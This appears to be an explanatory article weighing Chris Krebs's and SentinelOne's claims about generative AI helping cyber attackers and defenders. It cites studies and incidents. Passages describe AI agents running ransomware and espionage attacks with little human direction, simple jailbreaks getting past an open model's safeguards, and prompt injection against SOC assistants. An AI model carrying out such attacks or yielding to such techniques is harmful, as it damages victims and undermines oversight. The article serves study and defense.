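# Chris Krebs on Generative AI in Cyber Offense and Defense

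## Who is Chris Krebs, and where are his views on AI recorded?

Christopher Krebs (born 1977) is an American attorney and cybersecurity policy specialist. He was the first director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the US Department of Homeland Security that leads the country's civilian cyber defense. Between 2023 and 2025, after leaving government, he spoke and wrote about what generative AI (AI that produces text, code, sound or images on request) does for people who break into computer systems and for people who defend them. In August 2024 he judged that the defenders were ahead.

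### Career

Before he joined Homeland Security, Krebs led Microsoft's US cybersecurity policy work. He ran CISA from November 2018 until November 2020, when President Donald Trump fired him for contradicting false claims of fraud in that month's election. His training is in law and these jobs were in policy and management, so he came to the AI debate with broad knowledge of other organizations' security problems but no background in building models.

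In early 2021 Krebs and Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, founded a consultancy, the Krebs Stamos Group (KSG). SentinelOne, a security company whose software detects and responds to attacks on laptops, servers and cloud systems, bought KSG in November 2023. With the purchase, SentinelOne launched PinnacleOne, a strategic advisory group that would also work as a "think tank for hire". Krebs became president of PinnacleOne and chief intelligence and public policy officer of SentinelOne. Stamos became chief trust officer.

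In May 2024, Krebs also joined the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigates major cyber incidents (SentinelOne, 2024). He resigned from SentinelOne in April 2025 to fight Trump's order directing the Justice Department to investigate his work at CISA, according to CyberScoop's *Chris Krebs resigns from SentinelOne to focus on fighting Trump’s executive order*.

### An ordinary intrusion

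Much of what Krebs said about AI concerns large language models (LLMs), generative AI systems trained on text, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM can write an email, summarize a long record of computer activity, or turn a question in plain English into database code. These abilities are useful to both attackers and defenders.

Suppose an attacker who wants a company's customer records starts with its staff. Social engineering means tricking a person into giving access, information or money, and phishing is social engineering that uses deceptive messages. A clerk in accounts gets an email that appears to come from the IT department and links to a copy of the company's login page. An LLM can write that email without the clumsy grammar that used to give such messages away, and can write a different version for every colleague. The company may have a filter that uses a language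 model to flag the email before the clerk opens it.

The clerk types in a password, but the company also asks for a one-time code from a phone app. So the attacker telephones. Something like this happened to the software company Retool, whose own account SentinelOne quoted to the US government in SentinelOne's *Response to NIST AI RFI*. The caller posed as a member of the IT team, used generative AI to imitate a real employee's voice, and knew the office floor plan and the firm's internal processes. The employee on the line gave up a code. With it the attacker added a device to that employee's account, and from then on the attacker's device could produce valid codes too. (The system that clones a voice is generative AI, though it is not an LLM. Krebs and SentinelOne often wrote just "AI" for all of these, and for older detection software as well.)

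Once inside, the attacker looks for a vulnerability, a software flaw they can use, and finds a file server that nobody has updated in months. An exploit is the code or method that uses such a flaw. An LLM may help the attacker adapt a published exploit to this server. It may equally help the company's engineers find and fix the flaw first.

By now the intrusion has left traces: a new device on the clerk's account, a login at an odd hour, and unusual traffic to the file server. Security software sends alerts about some of these to the security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors an organization's systems and responds to attacks. A SOC can easily receive more alerts than its analysts can read. An LLM can summarize and group them, and may put the clerk's account near the top of the list.

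Sometimes an attack triggers no alert, and analysts depend on threat hunting, which means searching the organization's records for signs of an attack. Hunters usually write these searches in a specialist query language. An LLM lets them ask in plain words, for example, which accounts gained a new device this week and then opened the customer database. If nobody asks in time, the attacker copies the customer records and can use an LLM again to find the most valuable ones.

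Attackers and defenders use the same abilities at nearly every step, so a list of uses cannot settle the offense-defense balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more on net. That depends on factors outside the model, such as who adopts it sooner and how much harm a mistake does. An attacker loses almost nothing when a phishing email fails, while a SOC that dismisses the wrong alert may lose the customer records. On the other hand, the company owns the machines and the logs, and the attacker has to work in an unfamiliar system. The balance can also change from year to year as models improve and organizations catch up or fail to, so any judgment about it should include a date.

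### What Krebs said, signed and supervised

Fairly little of what Krebs thinks about AI is on record, and a good part of that comes through a company's communications. AI was only one of his subjects. He spoke about Chinese state hacking groups at SentinelOne's 2024 customer conference, according to the event's speaker page, OneCon's *Chris Krebs*.

The most direct evidence of Krebs's views comes from reporters who quoted him at events. The Cipher Brief (2023) reported that in June 2023, while still at KSG, he told the Cyber Initiatives Group Summit that China was top of mind but was "almost being supplanted by AI risk". The risk he went on to describe was employees pasting confidential material into public LLMs, which he thought companies had few ways to stop, so by "AI risk" he did not always mean attackers using AI.

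His best-known judgment, that defense was winning, comes from the AI Summit at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2024. The source, SiliconANGLE's *Defense leads in race to secure AI* (2024), quotes only about four sentences from Krebs on the point, chosen by a reporter. Stamos, not Krebs, says in the same article that the best defensive use of generative AI is "analyst efficiency."

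The next most direct source is a written piece, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI", published under Krebs's name in early 2024 in *PinnacleOne ExecBrief*, a newsletter for corporate executives. The phrase "raising the floor" comes from a heading in this brief and refers to the claim that AI helps the least skilled attackers most. The byline is probably more than a formality, since another issue of the newsletter has a different name on it. But the brief uses the corporate "we" throughout, with phrases like "SentinelOne has observed" and "SentinelOne assesses", and its stated purpose is to summarize a document that the company had already sent to the government. It is fair to hold Krebs to what he signed, but the byline doesn't show whether he drafted it.

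The brief is based on the filing that includes the Retool case. In October 2023 the White House issued an executive order on AI that gave several tasks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards and guidance. NIST (2023) then asked the public for comments by February 2, 2024. The filing is SentinelOne's response to that request. It cites a British government report of January 24, 2024, so the company was still working on it in the days before the deadline. The filing is 19 pages long and has no named author.

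Some signs suggest that Krebs's group contributed to SentinelOne's filing, though they don't make it a statement by Krebs. The filing links to an old KSG newsletter and has a long section on advising firms about AI risk, which was PinnacleOne's work. It also describes an era of "AI vs. AI", a phrase that appears in the signed brief and, slightly changed, in Krebs's remarks at Black Hat.

Krebs put his name to the claims that appear in both texts. The Retool case, a case study of Chinese research into automated hacking, and a list of five difficulties with AI security tools appear only in the longer filing, so those are SentinelOne's. The filing's section on criminals is headed "Up-leveling of cybercriminal capabilities", and the heading "Raising the Floor" is new in the brief. If Krebs edited the summary himself, the new heading may be his.

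The filing also raises some doubt about whether Krebs wrote a line attributed to him. In SentinelOne's announcement about the review board, he says that AI has "opened the door to new and increasingly sophisticated attacks". About three months earlier, the company had told NIST that generative AI "has opened the door to new and increasingly sophisticated threats". Krebs may have written both lines, but it seems at least as likely that someone in communications reused the sentence, as is common with press releases. Either way, the quotation is weaker evidence of his thinking than an unscripted remark on stage would be.

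The writings and speeches of Krebs's colleagues are the least direct evidence of his views. Cary wrote in SentinelOne's *PinnacleOne ExecBrief* about AI's potential for hacking and took a firm position on how much AI favors defenders. Another issue, on AI in cybersecurity, mostly presents Purple AI, the company's LLM assistant for security analysts. Stamos (2023) told a House subcommittee in December 2023 that AI gives attackers a powerful new tool and defenders new resources. These texts are good evidence of how people around Krebs thought. He presumably had no strong objection to what his own group published, but he may have disagreed with individual statements.

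In *Wide World of Cyber*, a SentinelOne-sponsored episode of the Risky Business podcast from May 17, 2024, Gray, Stamos and Krebs (2024) talked for 45 minutes about how AI would change cybersecurity. The episode should be one of the main sources for Krebs's views, but it contributes nothing here because a search turned up no transcript and the show notes are a few promotional lines that do not separate the speakers. The notes' prediction of fast change therefore cannot be attributed to Krebs.

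### Commercial interest

Most of Krebs's recorded views on AI date from his time as an employee of SentinelOne, which sold AI security products. CRN's *Krebs Leaves SentinelOne Amid Trump Administration Fight* (2025) reports that he had been on the company's advisory board since June 2021, so he already had a tie to it when he made his June 2023 remarks, before he took the job. Still, a warning about staff who paste secrets into ChatGPT does not look like a pitch for SentinelOne's software.

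A security vendor gains when customers believe that AI is making attackers stronger, and also when they believe that AI defenses work. Neither claim cuts against the vendor's interest, so neither deserves the extra weight that readers usually give to such admissions. The conclusion of SentinelOne's filing to NIST opens with a catalog of AI-driven threats and, before the end of the same page, lists the features of the "unified platform" that organizations need. The main example of AI for defenders in the signed brief is also a SentinelOne product, Purple AI.

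The claims could still be true. A company that monitors thousands of customers' systems sees attacks that outsiders do not, and it should know which tasks its analysts find tedious. SentinelOne also told NIST about problems with tools like its own, including poor data and the difficulty of trusting AI-generated alerts, which an ordinary advertisement would have left out. Krebs's broader claims, about who gains from AI and how quickly, can be checked against evidence from people with nothing to sell him or his customers. The claims about Purple AI have weaker support. Krebs wrote that with such tools even inexperienced teams could "rapidly expose" behavior that had previously taken trained analysts many hours to find. But SentinelOne sold the tool and was the only source on its performance, and neither the brief nor the filing includes any measurement of how much time it saved.

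## What did Krebs say attackers gain from generative AI?

In early 2024, Krebs predicted in *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* that AI would help unskilled attackers deceive people and help capable states in ways that defenders could hardly see. SentinelOne had just made the same case to NIST at greater length, and had included organized criminals, a middle group that Krebs left out of his summary. Much of the argument came from a January 2024 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which SentinelOne's footnotes cite for all three groups.

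### Raising the floor

Social engineering plays a part in most attacks because staff still make mistakes, even as security software improves. Generative AI makes it easy to produce material for a deception, such as a fluent email or an imitation of a familiar voice. SentinelOne pointed out that Microsoft's VALL-E model could clone a voice from three seconds of audio, which an attacker might take from a conference talk or an IT worker's voicemail. This saves practiced con artists some time, but the least skilled attackers gain most because they can attempt attacks that were previously beyond them. Krebs expected these "lesser skilled, opportunistic hackers" to combine text, voice and video, and to try to break in more often and on a larger scale.

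Both documents include a 2019 fraud in which criminals imitated the voice of a British energy company's chief executive and got a colleague to hand over $243,000. SentinelOne added the 2023 Retool breach and a US government alert. The alert described an impostor who moved a target from a poor-quality WhatsApp call to a Teams meeting and then to text messages before asking for a wire transfer.

These cases show that synthetic voices can fool people, but they are weak evidence about who gains. The Retool caller's inside knowledge suggests that the caller had prepared carefully and was not a beginner. The 2019 fraud happened three years before ChatGPT. Krebs also cited a 2022 survey in which two thirds of security professionals said deepfakes had featured in attacks they investigated. That figure counts investigators, so the share of attacks involving a deepfake could have been small.

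Later experiments tested whether AI makes deception easier. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), researchers sent 101 people one of four kinds of email: a control message, one written by human experts, one by an AI tool working alone, or one by AI with human help. The AI tool working alone matched the human experts and got four and a half times the control group's click rate, and adding human help improved the result only slightly.

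Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with 7,700 participants, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. Their system started with only an email address, collected personal information about its owner and used it to write a tailored message. According to the security vendor Phishing Tackle's account of the study, personalized messages had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones and cost about three US cents each. Attackers used to save such research for finance directors and system administrators, but at that price they can afford to do it for everybody.

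So the claim about cost has strong support. The claim about skill has less, because both research teams built their own tools, and a beginner may have to wait until somebody sells or shares one. A click is also not yet a break-in. (The researchers do advise organizations to assume that personalized phishing will eventually compromise some accounts, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where Czybik works.)

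In June 2023, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab ran a small experiment on skill, described in *Hacking with AI* (2024). Four people, three of whom had never written code, played hacking games using either ChatGPT or a search engine. ChatGPT got novices to working code faster, but they were poorly equipped to notice when it was wrong. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result suggests a condition Krebs didn't mention, which is that a beginner's gains depend on how reliable the model is, because the beginner can't correct it.

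### What criminals have done with it

By 2026 the models were far more reliable, and researchers could study records of real misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that their employer, the AI company Anthropic, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques, to classify what each account had asked Claude to do, and gave each account a risk score.

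On this evidence, Krebs's focus on deception was too narrow. About two thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware. Between the first and second halves of the year, phishing fell by 8.6%, while techniques attackers use after getting in, like looking for other accounts, became more common. The NCSC had expected any near-term help with malware and exploits to go to already capable attackers. SentinelOne and Krebs had both repeated its view that such work would still depend on human experts.

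The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase, but they also saw more people of low and medium skill using Claude for live operations inside networks. An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score.

That fits a rising floor, since people without much skill were attempting what used to take an expert, but it doesn't show that they gained the most. The correlation is weak but positive, so skilled attackers still scored somewhat higher, and the score combines how much Claude helped with how much harm might follow. The sample also excludes attackers who used a different model or weren't caught.

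The most striking case for the floor argument comes from the security company Sysdig. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what Sysdig considers the first ransomware attack (one that locks up data and demands payment) that an AI agent ran from end to end. The agent got into an exposed server, collected passwords, moved on to a company's production database, encrypted part of it, deleted much more and left a ransom note. When a login failed, the agent found the cause and fixed it in 31 seconds. None of the techniques were new. Clark concluded that the "skill floor" for ransomware had fallen to the price of running an agent, wording close to Krebs's.

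The person behind the attack still did a fair amount of the work. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark says that a human set up the servers, gave the agent its task and chose the victim. The agent also used a database login that it hadn't found during the attack, so somebody had probably obtained it earlier. Outsiders don't know how skilled the attacker was. Sysdig, like SentinelOne, sells protection against such attacks.

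If unskilled people can now attack at scale, the number of victims should eventually rise. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman compared polls that the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos ran in June and September 2026, and found no detectable increase among the US public. But three months is a short window, and a survey of individuals could easily miss attacks on companies.

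SentinelOne expected organized criminals to gain less at first because they already employ skilled people. Their early gain would come after the break-in. Gangs steal more files than they can read, and AI could pick out the valuable ones, which makes a ransom demand more effective. Later, SentinelOne expected these groups to build AI tools that would spread through "ransomware-as-a-service", in which developers rent out their malware. The agent in the Sysdig case similarly ranked databases by expected return, but to decide which to delete.

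### "Nascent" or already spreading?

SentinelOne was inconsistent about how much of this had already happened. In the introduction to its filing, it called the current effects of AI "nascent". In the conclusion, it said it was observing "a proliferation of adaptive malware, polymorphic malware and autonomous malware propagation". That means malware that changes its behavior or code to escape detection, or that spreads without human direction. SentinelOne gave no cases or figures to support this. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the NCSC's view, quoted in the same filing, that AI could write malware able to evade current filters only if it was trained on good exploit data.

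The conclusion may refer to older techniques, since polymorphic malware existed decades before LLMs. If not, "nascent" looks like the better description. In February 2024, DFRLab found no evidence that an LLM could carry out several phases of an attack without human help. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a running list of published reports, includes only five attacks from 2023 in which attackers used, or probably used, AI. Krebs kept "nascent" in his brief and dropped the malware passage.

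### Attacks without fingerprints

Krebs thought that many uses of AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities might leave no sign of AI, and that capable states were "best placed to fully leverage the AI frontier". SentinelOne used China as a case study to explain why. Universities with ties to the Chinese security services host research on AI for attack and defense. China also holds competitions in finding, exploiting and patching flaws automatically, and has built a cyber range (a mock network for rehearsing attacks) with a lot of computing power.

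All of that work happens before the attack or away from the victim. If a model finds a flaw in a server, the attacker exploits it just as if a person had found it. Later in 2024, Krebs's PinnacleOne colleague Dakota Cary wrote in the brief *AI's Potential for Hacking* that Chinese researchers seemed to be trying to copy target networks so that AI could plan the route least likely to set off an alarm. The defender would then see an ordinary attack or nothing. Only an unusual pace might reveal the use of AI, and SentinelOne doubted that any one company could see enough of China's operations to judge their pace.

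The reasoning seems partly right, but it makes the forecast hard to test, because an attack that used AI without leaving any sign of it looks the same as an attack that didn't use AI. And some attackers have left many signs of AI use. The agent in the Sysdig case filled its code with plain-English notes about what it was doing and why, which people rarely write in throwaway commands. Clark suggests that defenders use such notes to detect attacks.

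Neither Krebs nor SentinelOne considered another source of evidence, the company that runs the model. Anthropic could map the work of 832 accounts because it had records of what they asked Claude to do, regardless of what the victims could see. An attacker who runs a model on their own hardware leaves no such records.

### Openly released models

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. SentinelOne told NIST that such releases would give more people "close-to-frontier" AI with fewer controls on its use. It cited Meta's Llama 2 and Mark Zuckerberg's promise to develop open-source artificial general intelligence. This forecast is the company's, since Krebs mentioned open-source models only in passing, as a complication for corporate planning.

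It has held up well. In October 2026, Barry compared open and closed models on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, just below the 162 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in April (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

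In July the UK's AI Security Institute had reached a similar figure with its own evaluations. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute tested an earlier GLM model, so we can't tell from the two estimates whether the gap grew or shrank over the summer.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also support SentinelOne's point about weaker controls, though they work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never past those of the Claude models tested. It adds that defenders can use the same open model. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia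 and New Zealand) had warned that AI was speeding up attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep the strongest hacking abilities out of the wrong hands.

### Cary's doubts

Cary's own view was more skeptical than SentinelOne's conclusion to NIST.

Cary criticized headlines about AI writing exploits. Academics had shown that LLMs could write exploits for publicly known flaws, and Cary replied that this was possible because the flaws were public. Cary said a model that looks up and assembles known information was neither new nor "game changing".

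That was a fair reading of the papers, but it no longer holds up as a judgment of the danger. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked backward from the fixes to working exploits and compromised six recent releases. It depended on public information, as Cary would have expected, but the result still mattered because the model produced the exploits before users received the fixes.

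Cary also thought that most attackers could reach their goals easily enough without AI, and this part still looks right. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, published in September 2026, the security practitioner Adrian Sanabria saw no increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws. He guessed that flaws several years old were "keeping attackers well fed". The attack that Sysdig described also relied on old weaknesses.

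Cary thought defenders were unlikely to find "a fully autonomous agent on their network hacking away" because governments run hacking operations under legal rules and oversight, and often want to be able to deny them. An agent making its own decisions on an enemy's network puts legal compliance, oversight and deniability at risk, and might expose a valuable system. Cary thought governments might accept these risks only if better defenses forced them to. Cary found it more plausible that an agent would stay outside the network and send commands to simpler tools.

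That matched the record in 2024. *AI Hacking Incidents* has 27 reports for that year, and in none of them did AI carry out attack work by itself or with partial human direction. It did so in 13 of 80 reports in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026, up to November 17. Because these are published reports, some of the rise may come from people looking harder. Full autonomy is still uncommon, with AI running the attack on its own in 25 of the 289 cases since 2023.

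One of the best-documented cases is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, which compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. According to Guru and colleagues, Claude ran on a machine the attackers had set up and operated hacking tools from there, much as Cary had imagined. But the attackers also let it decide what to do next and which data to take, which Cary had expected operators to control themselves. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) relays secondhand reports of what may be a more recent example, in which suspected Chinese actors used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country that August.

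Cary's argument is weaker for criminals, who have no lawyers or oversight committees to satisfy. But they can still lose by giving up control. The agent in the Sysdig case never saved the encryption key, so the victim company couldn't have recovered its database even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is also a standard example from Bitcoin's technical documentation. It belongs to a live wallet, and Clark couldn't tell whether the attacker had chosen it or the model had reproduced it from its training data, in which case the ransom would have gone to a stranger.

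## What did Krebs say defenders gain, and what did he advise?

In his 2024 brief, Krebs argued that security analysts are short of attention. They suffer from "alert fatigue" and lose hours piecing together ambiguous information. He concluded that "security problems are becoming data problems", meaning roughly that a company's records may well contain the evidence of an attack, but someone has to find it. He proposed an LLM that lets analysts question those records in plain language instead of code. He expected even inexperienced or understaffed teams to benefit, so the technology would raise the floor for defenders as well as attackers.

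### One question, step by step

Krebs gave the example of an analyst asking Purple AI, "Is my environment infected with SmoothOperator?" He took it almost word for word from SentinelOne's product announcement, *Purple AI*, which describes it in more detail. In the SmoothOperator attack of March 2023, attackers tampered with the installer of 3CXDesktopApp, a program for voice and video calls, so that companies that installed it also got the first stage of a program that steals information (SentinelOne, 2023).

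Purple AI first has to turn the question into a search of the company's logs, such as a search for every computer that ran the tampered installer. If the search filters on the wrong column, it may return nothing, and the analyst will probably conclude that no computer ran the installer. Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models*, tested this kind of translation on 230 questions about Microsoft's security logs. Their best system wrote queries that used real columns 91% of the time, but it scored only 0.66 out of 1 for reading the right tables and 0.54 for filtering on the right columns. Those two scores penalize harmless extras, and newer models may well do better. Still, a query can run without errors and search for the wrong thing, and even a correct query misses any computer that doesn't send its logs.

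Purple AI then shows a table of results with a written summary. In SentinelOne's sample, three computers at one site have the malware. One of them has 22 detections, which Purple AI interprets as a sign that the malware is "persistent" and has been active for some time. That could be right, but SentinelOne's software was blocking and quarantining the tampered installers, so 22 detections might also mean that it stopped the same installer 22 times.

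Purple AI also suggests follow-up questions and actions, such as disconnecting affected computers from the network or suspending a user's account. The analyst can start these with one click. If the summary is wrong, the analyst may take a healthy server offline.

The analyst makes the decision, and can get it wrong even when the software is right. SentinelOne's software began flagging the 3CX program on March 22, 2023. The same day, users started discussing online whether these were false alarms, according to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* (2023). SentinelOne published its account of the attack a week later. Until then, an analyst had no reason to ask about "SmoothOperator". They needed to know why their security software had flagged a program they trusted. An LLM might help explain that, but that is harder than looking up a threat that already has a name.

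As a safeguard, analysts can view and check the translated query, according to SentinelOne's *Transform SecOps with Purple AI, Now Generally Available*. This is most useful to someone who could have written the query anyway. A beginner has the same problem as the novice hackers in DFRLab's experiment.

### Four uses and five obstacles

Threat hunting was one item on a longer list that SentinelOne gave NIST. The company arranged the list under four functions from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to organizing a company's defenses:

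- **Identify:** watch network traffic and user behavior for anything unusual, help to verify users, and scan for vulnerabilities.
- **Protect:** filter phishing emails, block known malware and enforce limits on who can open what.
- **Detect:** find and sort possible threats in large stores of security data.
- **Respond:** rank incidents, automate threat hunting and speed up the work of establishing what happened and who did it.

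Much of this doesn't need generative AI. Email filters and anomaly detectors used machine learning long before ChatGPT, so evidence that they work is only weak evidence that Purple AI does.

SentinelOne also told NIST about five obstacles. Good data is hard to get, and attackers may tamper with it. A tool that raises fewer false alarms tends to miss more attacks, and analysts need to understand its verdicts before they can trust them. Integration with older systems is complicated and takes computing power. Security tools handle personal data, which is subject to privacy laws that differ between countries. The last obstacle, which SentinelOne called "human factors", is the need for expert staff and continuous training.

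It's a pity that Krebs left these obstacles out of his brief. Its readers were executives who might have to decide whether to buy such a tool, and the last obstacle is hard to reconcile with the promise to inexperienced teams.

### Do the tools save time?

Researchers have tested several assistants similar to Purple AI. Much of the evidence on speed comes from Microsoft, which sells Security Copilot. In a 2023 Microsoft trial with 149 novices, those who used Security Copilot worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate. This result is the most direct support for Krebs's claim about inexperienced analysts. However, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review, notes that Microsoft was evaluating its own product and that nobody has independently replicated the result.

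In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) studied live operations and found that organizations that adopted Security Copilot saw their average time to resolve an incident fall by about 30% relative to non-adopters. They couldn't establish that the tool caused the drop, and companies that buy new AI software may also be improving their SOCs in other ways.

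The largest gain comes from a later Microsoft experiment. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional analysts sort suspicious emails with or without help from an AI agent. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assuming the agent made no mistakes. About 83% of that gain came from letting the agent close the emails it judged harmless, so analysts spent no time on them. With a less accurate agent and more malicious mail in the queue, the gain was about threefold.

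Bono also planted errors to see how people would react. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, against 17% for analysts working alone. Their trust was reasonable, since Bono had told them that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct. Bono concludes that people add little by rechecking emails the agent has cleared. Skipping that check may be sensible when time is short, but the company would then miss the attacks that the agent misses.

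Outside Microsoft, Banstola, Irving and colleagues built an assistant for a university security operations center and watched six analysts use it on 108 real tickets (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026). The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded the work. For the three heaviest users, the assistant saved an estimated 30–50% of the time per ticket. This estimate is rough because the analysts guessed how long their work took without the assistant and chose which tickets to give it.

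The analysts trusted the assistant's research more than its judgment. They reused at least part of its text on 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. Sometimes they had context that the assistant lacked. For example, it was uncertain about a kind of network tunnel that would look suspicious in many companies, but the analysts knew that students set them up all the time. Analysts used the assistant on only three tickets in the first four weeks. Use rose sharply after the researchers added screenshots of the original sources, which let analysts check a claim without repeating the search.

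Once, the assistant invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst caught the error by asking where the address had come from. The researchers had expected some such errors and gave access only to analysts managers considered experienced. The study therefore supports Krebs's claim about saving time but can't support his claim about beginners.

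Other analysts also seem to want help from AI while making the judgments themselves. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The analysts mostly wanted it to explain commands or polish their writing. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems, so it couldn't search the logs as Purple AI does. But *AI cybersecurity study*, a summary from CSIRO, the Australian science agency involved, adds that the analysts preferred evidence and context to support their own decisions.

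The reluctance has persisted even as models have improved. Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). Most valued LLMs for routine work such as reports but rejected them for core decisions such as analyzing an incident. As they handed more work to LLMs, they worried less about false alarms and more about everyone missing attacks because they relied on the model. Bono's 46% suggests that this worry was justified.

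Krebs's claim about speed therefore looks sound, with most estimates of the gain between a quarter and a half. His claim that an inexperienced team can do an expert's work is much weaker. An LLM can give a beginner the query and even the report that an expert would write, but the beginner still has to notice when one of them is wrong.

### Confidential data in public chatbots

Staff can also expose a company's confidential data by pasting it into a public chatbot. This was the "AI risk" that Krebs compared with China at the June 2023 summit. He said almost every organization was bringing AI into its work, "either intentionally or unintentionally", and he doubted that anyone yet understood the possible consequences of such a data breach.

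The Cipher Brief supported this with figures from the security company Cyberhaven. More than one in ten employees had used ChatGPT at work, and nearly 9% had pasted company data into a chatbot, so most of those who had used one had probably given it company data. One executive pasted in the company's strategy for the year and asked for slides. A doctor entered a patient's name and medical details to generate a letter to an insurer.

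In both cases, the text ends up on another company's servers, and its owner no longer controls it. The Cipher Brief also relayed Cyberhaven's warning that a stranger might learn such secrets by asking the chatbot. That seems less likely, because the provider would have to train a model on the conversation and the model would have to memorize it.

Krebs saw few ways to prevent this, but JPMorgan Chase and Verizon had already blocked ChatGPT. A month before he spoke, eSentire's analysts were instead using GPT-4 through a company gateway. OpenAI had agreed to delete their data after 30 days and not train on it, and eSentire still barred them from entering confidential material. The university SOC later went further and ran its models on its own hardware. These arrangements protect data only when staff use the approved tool.

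### Three stances, six risks and no clear owner

By early 2024, SentinelOne was sorting its clients into three groups. "No-Go" firms, a shrinking minority, banned outside AI tools, in some cases because they ran critical infrastructure. "Go Slow" firms tried small pilot projects under policies that SentinelOne called "hard-to-enforce but easy-to-reference". "YOLO" ("you only live once") firms rushed ahead with AI to beat their competitors. These labels are SentinelOne's, as Krebs mentioned three stances in his brief but didn't name them.

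Firms in all three groups worried about "Shadow AI", the use of AI tools against company policy and without the security team's knowledge. Krebs raised the same concern in 2023, though not by that name. SentinelOne expected Shadow AI to grow as cheap tools improved, because staff without an approved tool would have more reason to get around the rules. By that reasoning, a ban alone could make the problem worse.

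Krebs and SentinelOne both told firms to consider six areas of risk: regulatory and compliance, technology and security, data and privacy, reputational, legal, and operational disruption. The doctor's letter could cause trouble in most of them, because it exposes a patient's data, may break health privacy law, could lead to a lawsuit and would embarrass the hospital. Operational disruption is more about dependence. SentinelOne warned that a firm might build its work around one AI supplier and be unable to switch when a better one came along.

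This checklist is reasonable, but it doesn't help a firm decide what to do first. SentinelOne's more practical suggestion was to start by listing what staff already use AI for. SentinelOne, which as a security vendor would stand to benefit, also expected a market for new products to manage these risks.

The most useful point in Krebs's advice is that in many firms it was "not clear who owns" several of the new problems. One is model poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. Another is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The AI developers may assume that the security team is handling these attacks, while the security team regards the model as the developers' product. A SOC assistant is an obvious target because it constantly reads emails and files that attackers wrote. Thurner and colleagues had left such attacks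 out of their interview questions, but practitioners kept bringing them up.

### Voluntary guidance or binding rules?

Krebs repeated three recommendations that SentinelOne had made to NIST. NIST should use the same terms in its AI Risk Management Framework as in its Cybersecurity Framework. It should also write separate versions for different industries, and for small firms as well as large ones, and aim for voluntary adoption.

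The last request is narrower than it sounds, because NIST doesn't regulate companies and Krebs wrote that prescriptive rules were a matter for Congress and the executive branch. SentinelOne also warned against badly designed mandatory rules, citing the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires outside assessments of some high-risk products. It wrote that Europe had too few assessors and that "the result is large bottlenecks in supply chains". The Act was not yet in force, so the bottlenecks were a forecast. SentinelOne's source was a November 2023 letter from the trade association DigitalEurope, whose title says only that the Act "risks creating" disruption.

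SentinelOne's description of its own clients is a decent argument for binding rules. The company portrayed the YOLO firms as trying to "outmaneuver regulators" in markets where the first mover earns enough to ignore the harm to others. Such a firm has little reason to follow voluntary guidance, and a careful competitor may lose business by following it. A law would apply to both, and it would also protect people like the doctor's patient, who had no say in the hospital's approach to AI.

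The best opposing argument is probably that the technology changes quickly. MIT CISR, a research center on information systems, describes a company it calls FinCo, where an executive complained that governance built for 50-year life cycles fails when the technology "transforms every 18 months". Detailed rules about particular tools would soon be outdated, but a law can require a result, such as keeping patients' records out of public chatbots, and let companies work out how to achieve it.

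### "Secure by design"

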